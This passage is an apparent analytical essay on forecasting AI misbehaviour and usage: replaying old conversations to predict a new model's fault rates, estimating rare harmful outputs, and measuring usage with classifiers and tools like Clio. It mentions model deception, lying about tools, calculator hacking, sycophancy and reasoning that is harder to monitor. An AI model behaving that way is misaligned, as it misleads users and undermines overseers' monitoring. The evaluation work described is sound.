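The simulation had more trouble beating a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each fault would be as common in GPT-5.4 as it had been in GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but a test of the overall difference found no sign of an advantage (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, so the simpler forecast was bound to do well in those categories, while the simulation added errors of its own.

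Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation beat the forecast of no change in 8. OpenAI stresses this result in its announcement, reasonably arguing that large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But the result is also an example of the forecaster's dilemma. Selecting the large changes afterwards guarantees that the forecast of no change was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every case. Before release, a developer doesn't know which categories will change that much. If the simulation predicts that a fault will double, the developer wants to know how often such warnings come true, and the success rate among large changes that happened doesn't show that.

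The forecasts and outcomes were also strongly correlated across 60 pairs of category and model (r = 0.91). This is weaker evidence than it looks. Some faults are a hundred times as common as others, so a forecaster who knew only that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare would also get a high correlation.

Williams and colleagues registered a set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The April forecasts are the ones they report, so the reported results are blind, but they came too late to inform the release. The March forecasts beat the difficult prompts in 7 of 9 categories, though by a margin that could easily be luck (p = 0.13). After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its figures for the rival forecasts, and correcting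 them made the simulation look worse. They published the corrected version and warn against treating the simulation's narrow win over the difficult prompts (p = 0.047) as confirmation.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the replay is unrealistic or because people have started sending different messages. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from the period after its own release. A perfect replay would produce the same fault rates as the real conversations, so any difference must come from the replay. They then compared the fault rates from this replay with those from GPT-5.4's answers to the older conversations, which isolates the effect of changed messages.

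Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault actually occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies. It occurs 15 times per 100,000 when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations and 12 times when it replays the older ones. Replaying makes the estimate too low by a factor of 2, and using older conversations lowers it by a further factor of 1.25, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.5.

In the real data, most of the large errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected. This is encouraging for OpenAI, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will type.

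The small effect of changed messages is also the most interesting result for anyone worried about shifting use, but it applies to a few months between two versions of the same product. The rates drifted from week to week even for a single model, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt explain some of that drift. Williams and colleagues now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from a long period.

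By July 2026 OpenAI was using the method in its release reports. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that with Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the increase didn't materially change the risk. The replay's median error had fallen to a factor of 1.2, but this was measured by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, so it leaves out any error caused by changes in what people ask.

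According to the same document, OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. Checking the forecasts distinguishes this method from an ordinary test. A developer that keeps improving its simulation should probably keep the old version running until it has checked that version's forecasts.

### Replaying work that uses tools

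Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. A coding agent may call its tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second model make up the tools' responses instead. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the model simulating the tools the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood that day, a collection of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. After this change, the judge picked the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, close to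 the 50% expected from random guessing.

This makes it plausible that the method can work for agents, though a continuation can be convincing and still be an inaccurate forecast. The record of the original session also helps less when the new model approaches the task differently, as new models often do.

### Whose conversations?

The main study excluded conversations from business accounts, from companies that build on OpenAI's models, and from Codex. It also excluded temporary chats, chats with a file attached, and chats from users who had told OpenAI not to use their data to improve its models.

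Some of these gaps are large, since the forecasts don't cover the customers of a deployer like Klarna, or anyone who uploads a photograph of a rash or a tenancy agreement. People may well choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive. If so, the sample is thinnest where some of the worst mistakes would happen. Privacy justifies most of these exclusions, but the rates describe only the remaining conversations.

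Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, therefore tried the same method on about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, which dates from 2023 and 2024. They had reason to expect poor results, because the conversations were old and came from people who knew that others would read them. About two-thirds contained no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

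In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of them were off by a factor of about 11 or less, which is a wide margin. For six categories closely connected with agents and tools, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. The WildChat users who chatted with GPT-3.5 in 2023 had few chances to give it the kind of work in which those faults arise.

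Outsiders also usually can't read a model's reasoning, the text it writes for itself before answering, which OpenAI's graders use to detect some kinds of deception. Without the reasoning, the average error for signs of misalignment on WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance. OpenAI may lose some of this advantage too, since Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become drastically harder to monitor.

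Anyone can run public conversations through any company's model, which they can't do with private ones. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. The resulting ranking of the models agreed closely with one from Petri, a testing tool made by Anthropic. Sheahan and Carroll concede that an OpenAI judge might favour other OpenAI models, although an older OpenAI judge gave nearly the same order. They also suspect that both rankings may mostly reflect ordinary mistakes such as made-up facts. If so, the agreement doesn't show that either ranking measures rare and dangerous behaviour.

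### Faults too rare to sample

A simulation can find a fault only if it occurs at least once in the sample. If a fault has frequency *p* and the developer samples *n* conversations independently, each conversation misses it with probability 1 − *p*, so

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the developer would need about 30 million conversations. In general, a 95% chance requires about three divided by *p* conversations, where *p* is the fault's rate per conversation.

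After release the same fault would not be rare in absolute terms. ChatGPT's users were sending 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, which gives the following figures if each message gets one reply and the simulation replays one reply from each conversation:

| Frequency of the fault | Chance of appearing in a million sampled replies | Expected cases per week after release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | over 99.9% | 180,000 |
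| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 18,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 1,800 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 180 |

The grader also has to recognise the fault. If it catches only half the cases, the 10% chance of finding one falls to 5%. False alarms are a worse problem when faults are this rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms in a million replies, with only a 10% chance that those replies included a real case. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and still uses red teams and other targeted tests for anything rarer.

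Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. If every case of a one-in-ten-million fault falls in the riskiest thousandth of conversations, the fault occurs in one in 10,000 of those, and a sample of 30,000 of them would probably contain it. OpenAI has also described LASER, a method that uses models to pick the conversations most worth checking. But the developer has to know which conversations are risky, which brings back some of the guesswork that random sampling removed.

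Another approach is to extrapolate from a sample of requests to a larger number. A model's replies are partly random, so it may refuse the same request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model would comply with each of many requests. They found that the highest probabilities grew in a regular pattern as the number of requests increased, and they could extend this pattern beyond the sample.

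To illustrate the extrapolation with invented figures, suppose a tester tries 1,000 requests. The most dangerous 1% each have at least a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of getting a harmful reply, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. The exponent shrinks to three-quarters of its size, from −4 to −3, when the requests are ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the exponent will be −2.25 for the worst request in 10,000 and about −1.7 for the worst in 100,000. The worst request in 100,000 would then get a harmful reply about 2% of the time, although no request in the test came close to that rate.

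When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Forecasts this rough are useful mainly for deciding whether to worry. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, such as a recipe for chlorine gas, because repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues also based each forecast on only the ten highest probabilities, so an unlucky sample can throw it off.

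Later work has made direct measurement more efficient. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. One version of Llama complied with 1.6% of the requests when they sampled a single reply to each, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. To avoid so many tries, they altered a model to make harmful replies more likely, then weighted each reply to correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to produce a certain reply, that reply counts as a hundredth of a case. This gave similar estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. Pernice and Aranguri report a 30-fold gain in efficiency on a small model with a related technique.

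Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, even with no harmful intent, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A precise figure for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask in their own words. Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, and they studied changes only in the number of requests, not the kind.

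### New behaviour in familiar uses

If a use never appears in the old conversations, drawing more of them won't reveal it. Its frequency *p* is zero, so the chance of finding it at least once in *n* conversations, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is also zero however large *n* is.

Replaying old conversations can reveal a new behaviour even if it doesn't appear in them. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, yet Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found it before release by replaying conversations with the previous model. Sheahan and Carroll also found it using WildChat conversations, which took place before GPT-5.1 existed, at a rate similar to that in real use. People were already asking questions that involved some arithmetic, and these were enough to trigger the new behaviour. A replay might also have exposed the flattery in the GPT-4o update, because people were already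 asking ChatGPT for personal advice, provided that the graders or the audit had been looking for it.

Testing a new model on past conversations won't reveal uses that don't appear in them. If Western Union had read a year's worth of telegrams over a telephone line in 1877, it would have learned how clearly the telephone carried stock orders, but not that women would use it to talk about clothes for three-quarters of an hour, because nobody had ever sent a telegram like that.

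An AI developer is in the same position when a model gains a new ability. Suppose a chatbot becomes able to make phone calls. Its old conversations include people asking what to say to a landlord, and replaying them with the new model will show how well it writes the script. The replay won't show how the model behaves when the landlord loses his temper. It also won't include requests that make sense only once the model can make calls, such as a request to ring an ex-partner every ten minutes.

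Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as conditional on the conversations they sampled, and write that their results are not "evidence of robustness to any step-changes in model affordances". They list new applications, outside tools, world events and the seasons among the things that could make past conversations a poor guide.

The method starts to cover a new feature once people use it, because their conversations enter the next sample. But at first, few conversations involve the new use. If it makes up 0.01% of traffic, a sample of 200,000 conversations will contain about 20 examples, and a fault that affects one in twenty of them will appear about once. A single case in 200,000 looks like noise, even though 5% of the people using the model this way are getting a bad answer. A developer could sample that use more heavily to measure the fault properly, but only after someone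 had noticed the use.

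## Can new uses be forecast before release?

Replaying old conversations can't show a use that nobody has tried yet, so a developer who wants to know about it before release has to forecast it. How hard that is depends on the kind of use:

- Shifts among known uses, such as programming taking up less of next year's messages. The developer has past figures and can extend the trend.
- Uses opened by a planned feature. If a chatbot is about to gain the ability to make phone calls, nobody has data on its calls yet, but the developer knows the feature is coming and can work out who might want it.
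- Uses that users invent for themselves. The developer has neither past figures nor a feature to reason from, and can at best guess how much of this there will be.

The list runs from easiest to hardest to forecast. Among past forecasts that were scored, those that extended a numerical trend did better than those that relied on opinion, and only shifts among known uses have a trend to extend.

### Writing a forecast that can be wrong

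Most predictions about use are too vague to check. To make a checkable one, a developer has to list the uses, including "other", and give each a share so that the total is 100%. The forecast also needs a date, a population and a measure. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that political questions made up between 5% and 18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations, while 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Nobody could score a forecast of "10% for politics" without knowing whether it meant 10% of queries or 10% of people.

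A simple score compares each forecast share *f* with the actual share *a*:

score = ½ × (|*f*₁ − *a*₁| + |*f*₂ − *a*₂| + … + |*f*ₙ − *a*ₙ|)

The score is the fraction of activity that the forecaster assigned to the wrong use, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The total is halved because each misplaced message counts twice, once as a shortfall in one use and once as an excess in another.

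In June 2024, 53% of ChatGPT's consumer messages were unrelated to work. A forecaster who expected no change would have predicted 53% non-work and 47% work. A year later the shares were 73% and 27%, so the forecast's error score is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. This forecast only copies the latest figures, so 0.20 is the score to beat. A forecaster who expected some drift and predicted 65% non-work would have scored 0.08.

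The choice of categories also affects the score. OpenAI's revised figures for July 2024 and September 2026 can be sorted into practical guidance, writing, technical work (programming, maths and data analysis), images and other media, and everything else. With these categories, a forecast of no change between those dates would have scored 0.22. Merging technical work with images and other media would have improved the score to 0.15, because the fall in one offsets most of the rise in the other. Forecasts are therefore comparable only if they use the same categories. Because OpenAI has restated its earlier figures, forecasters should also name the version of the data that will be used for scoring.

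Small uses barely affect this score, even when they are dangerous. If a developer forecasts no messages for a use that ends up with 0.1% of them, the mistake adds at most 0.001 to the score. At 18 billion messages a week, that share is 18 million messages, and they might all be requests to undress somebody in a photograph. Forecasting five percentage points too many for recipes and five too few for letters would add 50 times as much to the score. Reserving a share for "other" doesn't help, because if a forecaster reserves 5% and gets that total right, the category adds nothing to the score, whatever it contains.

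Dangerous uses therefore need separate yes-or-no forecasts, such as a 30% chance that more than 10,000 people a week will misuse an image tool in this way within a month of launch. The Brier score, a common penalty for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). If the misuse happens, a 30% forecast scores 0.49 and a 1% forecast scores 0.98.

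Besides its accuracy, a forecast can be judged by its effect on decisions. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* treats a forecast as successful if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it. A developer who estimates a 30% chance of a particular abuse and builds a defence against it may have decided well even if the abuse never happens.

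### Asking experts

Forecasters who have no trend to extend often turn to a panel of experts. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the decades after the Second World War, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers, usually over several rounds. This stops one forceful person from dominating. But the National Academies note that some researchers think the emphasis on consensus suppresses valuable information. Unusual ideas about how people might use a product are easily lost this way. Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, adds that people who choose to become experts in a field may have a vested interest in its growth.

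The closest thing to a usage forecast for AI comes from a panel of 339 experts, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The median expert expected that by 2030 generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours, and that 15% of adults would use AI every day for companionship, emotional support or similar purposes, up from 6%.

The forecast about work shows how a bad baseline can spoil a good question. The experts saw a figure of 2% for recent use, taken from an early version of another study. A later version put the figure for November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' forecast for 2030 was nine times the figure they saw, but little more than four times the corrected one. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a question on a prediction market, the panel expected 4% for 2025,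 a level that use may have already reached when the experts were asked.

Both questions were about existing uses, and neither required the experts to name a new one. Few other forecasts of how people would use AI appeared in 2025 and 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's later results, which are about what AI will be able to do and when. Developers publish figures on past use, but no large developer seems to have published a forecast of what share of its next model's use would go to each purpose.

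### The deepfakes of 2024

Many people did forecast that AI-made disinformation would flood the 2024 elections. Hetzner (2024), in *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn*, pointed out that 44,000 votes in three states had decided the American election of 2020. A warning that deepfakes could decide an election that close can't be wrong, because almost anything could decide it.

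Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) put a more precise question to forecasters on its website: would a politician in a G20 country blame the loss of a major election on a deepfake before 2025? The answer was no, and the crowd's final forecast was 1%. That forecast is weak evidence of foresight, because the question stayed open until 31 December 2024, when the elections were over. Across the whole period the crowd scored −51.7, on a scale where always answering 50% scores zero, so its forecast must have been above 50% at some point.

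Because Slovakia is not in the G20, the wording also excluded what the Munich Security Conference considers perhaps the most worrying case. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a faked recording appeared in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party then lost unexpectedly, though nobody knows whether the recording affected the result.

Studies of the 2024 elections mostly found much less AI-made disinformation than people had feared. Gizmodo reports that the News Literacy Project collected more than 1,000 pieces of misinformation about the American election, and that only 6% involved AI. In India, Tech Policy Press reports, AI was involved in 2% of the stories that a Google fact-checking project reviewed. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) cites an Alan Turing Institute count of 27 viral AI-made items across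 the British, French and EU elections. OpenAI shut down more than 20 influence operations aimed at elections, but Tech Brew (2024) reports that they hadn't attracted much of an audience. These counts leave out undetected fakes and don't show how many people believed the items.

Political use of AI was nevertheless common in some places. Shukla and Schneier (2024), in *Indian election was awash in deepfakes*, describe campaigns that used AI to impersonate candidates, celebrities and dead politicians, and cite estimates that millions of voters saw the deepfakes. They still judge AI a net benefit to Indian democracy.

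In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed WIRED magazine's worldwide list of political AI content. They found no intent to deceive in half of the 78 cases. Of 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 were attempts to improve campaign material, and one Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to talk to voters. The list is probably incomplete, and Kapoor and Narayanan were checking their own earlier prediction that there would be no flood of deceptive AI content. But if they are roughly right, the people who forecast a flood gave too much weight to deception and too little to open campaigning.

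### Two years later

Spending on AI-made ads grew sharply in the 2026 American midterm elections. The Wesleyan Media Project detected less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in 2024, but more than $137 million, on 220 videos, by 11 October 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). More than 70% of the videos carried no notice that they used AI. The final total was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

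These sums are what campaigns paid to show the ads, so an ad's full amount counts even if AI supplied only a shot of a handshake. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) explains that its researchers find the ads through news reports, disclaimers and obvious deepfakes, and surely miss others. They described this as a new line of analysis in May 2026, so more thorough searching may explain some of the increase, but it could hardly explain a factor of 3,000.

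Some of the new ads were the kind people had feared in 2024. Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas showed an AI-made version of his opponent, James Talarico, who won the race, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech he never gave. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that the ads generally failed to sway voters, but Paxton's loss doesn't show how he would have done without them.

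Forecasters rarely made separate predictions about when a flood of fakes would come, how large it would be, and whether it would decide elections. A prediction of a flood by 2024 would have been wrong, but the same prediction for 2026 would have been right about the amount. There is little evidence so far that fakes have decided elections.

### What does a feature make cheap?

Kapoor and Narayanan based their prediction on the argument that generative AI cuts the cost of producing a false story but not the cost of getting people to see it. Distribution, they argued, was what limited propagandists. They estimated that someone could have made each of the 39 deceptive items without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

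A developer can apply the same reasoning to a planned feature by breaking an activity into steps and asking whether the feature makes the difficult step easier. Suppose a fake clip of a candidate costs $300 to make by hand and $3 with AI, and showing it to a million voters costs $20,000. AI then reduces the total cost by about 1.5%. But a man who wants to humiliate a colleague with a faked nude picture can post it under her photograph for free. If the picture also costs $300 by hand and $3 with AI, his total cost falls by 99%. Anyone who applied this reasoning to Grok's image editing before its launch would have foreseen the abuse that followed.

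Comparing costs works less well for the 2026 ads. Campaigns had always been able to afford a video editor, and usable AI video had existed for a couple of years. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that campaigns had held back because they worried about ethics and about how their own supporters would react. A forecast based on costs would have left out that worry and so gotten the timing of the ads wrong.

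The claim that AI doesn't make distribution easier may also be weakening. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 stories under their names in small and medium-sized news outlets. The writing was convincing enough that legitimate outlets published some of the stories before OpenAI stopped the operation, so in those cases the model also helped with distribution.

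This method works only if someone thinks of the activity first. It suits uses that a planned feature would make possible, because the feature narrows the range of activities to consider.

### Watching people try it

Lead users, who are ahead of most others on some trend, can show a developer a use before the wider market wants it. Eric von Hippel reports that at the manufacturer 3M, projects that drew on lead users produced ideas with forecast sales more than eight times those of ordinary projects. But these were 3M's forecasts, so they don't show what customers went on to buy.

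To forecast new uses of AI, developers can often look to customers who have already worked around a missing feature. Before a chatbot can make phone calls, for example, a few customers will probably have connected the model to a phone service themselves, and the developer can ask them why. Most of these customers will be programmers, so what they do is better evidence of what is possible than of what will be popular.

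A limited release reaches more ordinary people, but the record of such trials is poor. Elton found that very few trials of new telecommunications services over 25 years had shown significant demand, apart from those of audio conferencing. Success in a trial was also a poor predictor of wider use. A two-way cable television service for old people in Reading, Pennsylvania, continued long after its research grant ended, but the technology didn't spread. Elton thought a trial needed enough participants for users to have someone to contact, and had to last until the novelty wore off.

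Most AI products can easily meet the first condition, since people use them alone. Running a trial for long enough is harder. ChatGPT's existing users moved towards personal questions over about a year, and few developers would delay a release for that long. A short trial is better suited to finding out what people do with a new feature in their first weeks, which at least gives developers some data instead of a guess.

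Asking people what they would do is cheaper, but Elton saw no evidence that surveys of potential users had any value for predicting demand. He thought better of laboratory experiments, which can't predict demand but can test an assumption behind a plan. The promoters of video conferencing had assumed that people in business meetings needed to see one another. Experiments showed that the picture added much less than they thought, though by then they had committed a great deal of money, and in 1991 audio conferencing still earned far more. (Video calls have since become ordinary, so an experiment of this kind may be a poor guide once the technology is cheap.)

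Language models can now simulate users. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people and built a simulated version of each. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But if real people's opinions about a future service predict little about its use, accurate simulations of those opinions won't predict more. Simulated users can't show how many people will ask a phone-calling model to ring a landlord. They are more promising for testing how the model behaves during the call, such as what it says when the landlord loses his temper.

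Language models can suggest hundreds of possible uses in a few minutes, so fewer should be missed. Nobody seems to have published a test of how many later uses such a list would include. A developer could run one by taking a model trained before some past launch, showing it the announcement, asking for 200 uses and comparing them with what people went on to do.

A developer can estimate how much use will be of kinds people have yet to invent, without naming any of them. It can sort this month's messages using the list of uses it wrote two years ago and measure the share that fits no category. If that share is 6%, reserving only 1% for "other" in the next two-year forecast would be hard to defend. This works only if the old categories are narrow, because almost any new use would fit under a heading like "practical guidance".

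## How can a developer find out what its models are used for?

The telephone manager in Seattle had calls monitored to find out how much of his traffic was gossip. An AI developer already has a written record of most conversations, but there are billions, too many for its staff to read. People also discuss private matters in them, such as illnesses, debts and unannounced products. Developers therefore have language models read the conversations, and researchers see only totals or short descriptions.

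### Grouping similar conversations

Anthropic's tool for this is Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants done, leaving out private details.
2. A second model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
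3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. It places a centre for each group, assigns every conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats.
4. Another language model reads a sample of answers from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
5. Clio arranges the groups, often thousands of them, under broader headings, so an analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to dark comedies.

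If someone asks for help with a letter about mould in their flat, the analyst sees only a group with a title like "Write to landlords about repairs", not the letter or the address. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then reads the remaining summaries and removes any that contain private information, including facts about a 15-person business or a small village. In a check on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries.

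In an accuracy test, Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics under the right broad heading, against 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably less tidy, though. Clio puts each conversation in only one group, but Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. In an earlier manual check, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their group's description.

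Grouping conversations can reveal patterns that no single one would. Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Individually, the conversations didn't break Anthropic's rules, but they were part of a spam operation, which Anthropic shut down. Anthropic also ran Clio after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because its staff knew they couldn't have anticipated every risk. But Clio needs many similar conversations to form a group, so it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

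Results also depend on how researchers word their questions. If they ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one. The instructions for naming groups also slightly favour clear descriptions of harm, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic warns that the published accuracy figures apply to topics, and that nobody validated Clio's judgements of users' emotions or Claude's behaviour in the same way.

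### Sorting messages into fixed categories

The ChatGPT usage figures come from classifiers, language models that choose a label from a fixed list. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes the process for the data up to December 2025. An internal tool removes identifying details from each message and separates it from the user's account. A model then reads the message, with up to ten earlier ones for context, and labels attributes such as its topic and whether it concerns work. It needs the context because a message like "make it shorter" can't be classified by itself. Labelling whole conversations would also be difficult because some people continue one conversation for months and cover many topics in it.

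How researchers draw the sample can change the answer even if every label is right. Suppose nine people each send one message about recipes and a tenth sends 91 messages of role play in a single conversation. Recipes are 90% of the conversations but 9% of the messages. The original ChatGPT study sampled conversations and took one message from each, while the later series samples messages directly. OpenAI acknowledges that this change alters some of the reported shares.

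OpenAI's researchers weren't allowed to read ChatGPT messages, so they compared the classifiers' labels with human judgements on WildChat, the public collection of conversations, instead. The blog Thoughtful Technologist reports that this check covered only 149 conversations and that the human annotators often disagreed with each other. A topic with a 2% share would appear about three times in a sample that small, too few to show how well the classifier recognises it.

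Classification errors also distort small categories the most. Suppose 2% of messages are about relationships, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also gives that label to 2% of all other messages. The reported share will be 1.8% + 1.96%, or about 3.8%, almost double the true share. With the same error rates, a category with a true share of 30% would be reported as 28.4%.

A classifier that works on WildChat may fail on other conversations. When Anthropic let outside researchers use Clio in 2026, it had them try their questions on WildChat first. Anthropic reports in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Yet *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* reused OpenAI's classifiers without a new manual check, on the grounds that earlier work had validated them.

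Whether a user completed their task can be harder to classify than the topic of the conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a language model to judge task completion. On a sample chosen to include every kind of label, the model agreed with one human annotator 52% of the time and with another 39%. In many of the "incomplete" cases, the user had no task and had only typed something like "Hi". Agreement rose to 72% and 81% after the researchers adjusted for how common each label was.

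### Comparing months or finding new uses

A developer can compare how its models are used from one month to another if it sorts conversations into the same categories each time. Anthropic's Economic Index uses the tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found more than 3,000 of these tasks among Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic also found that the ten most common tasks' share of conversations fell from 24% to 19% between November 2025 and February 2026.

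But a fixed list of tasks leaves little room for new uses. Almost every task in the February sample had already appeared in an earlier sample. This could mean that people had stopped finding new uses for Claude, or that their new uses were classified under existing tasks. Clio's own groups include people who wanted Claude to interpret their dreams or run a game of Dungeons & Dragons, which are rarely paid work.

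Grouping data by patterns found in the data itself can reveal such uses. In the ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, the groups included religious questions, health in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan.

The disadvantage is that two runs of Clio on the same conversations will produce different groups. Suppose 900 conversations are about rent disputes. The first run might put them all in one group, while the second might put 500 under "letters to landlords" and the other 400 in a larger group about legal rights. An analyst who compared the rent groups would see rent disputes fall by almost half, although the conversations were identical.

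Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common a use is, and open-ended groups for learning what each category contains. A developer can also turn a newly discovered group into a fixed category by defining it and having a classifier apply the definition to older conversations. If the developer still has those conversations, this shows when the use began.

### How much has a sample missed?

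A sample can also be used to estimate how much activity belongs to kinds that don't appear in it. The method is called Good–Turing, after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If *N* is the number of conversations and *n*₁ is the number that are each the only one of their kind, then

share of further conversations of unseen kinds ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

If 20,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are each the only one of their kind, about 2% of further conversations will be of kinds not yet seen.

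This works because, if we pick one of the million conversations at random, the chance that its kind doesn't appear among the others is exactly 20,000 in 1,000,000. For the next conversation from outside the sample, the chance that its kind doesn't appear in the sample is almost the same.

The estimate gives some idea of how common the missing kinds are, but it doesn't identify them. By the same formula as for rare faults, a kind that makes up more than about three conversations in a million would probably have appeared already, so the missing 2% must be spread over thousands of rare kinds. As the developer samples more conversations, it will find some of them, and the unseen share will fall.

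The number of conversations that are the only one of their kind depends on how narrowly a kind is defined. If "asking for a soup recipe" and "asking for a leek soup recipe" are different kinds, nearly every conversation will be the only one of its kind. A developer can't get this number from Clio's published groups, because k-means puts every conversation into some group and the privacy thresholds then remove the small groups. The developer would have to count the conversations that have no close match before grouping them. It could do this without revealing anything private, since it needs only the total.

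The estimate also assumes that people will keep using the model as they did when the developer took the sample, which is a reasonable assumption over a day but not over a year. If the developer adds phone calls to the model, 5% of conversations might soon be of kinds that were impossible before, but the estimate from last month's sample would still be 2%. A popular video showing a new way to use the model could have a similar effect within a day.

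A developer could turn this weakness into a test by estimating the unseen share at the end of each month and comparing it with the share of new kinds at the start of the next. If it expected 2% and found 3.5%, the difference would suggest that people had invented new uses or that different people had started using the models.

### Asking the people involved

Conversations often show what someone wanted but not why they wanted it or who they are. In April 2026 Anthropic launched a survey and linked the answers to a sample of each person's sessions. About 9,700 people remained after it excluded those with fewer than five sessions. Managers made up 23% of them, which the conversations alone wouldn't have shown. Management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, which suggests that managers mostly bring Claude other kinds of work.

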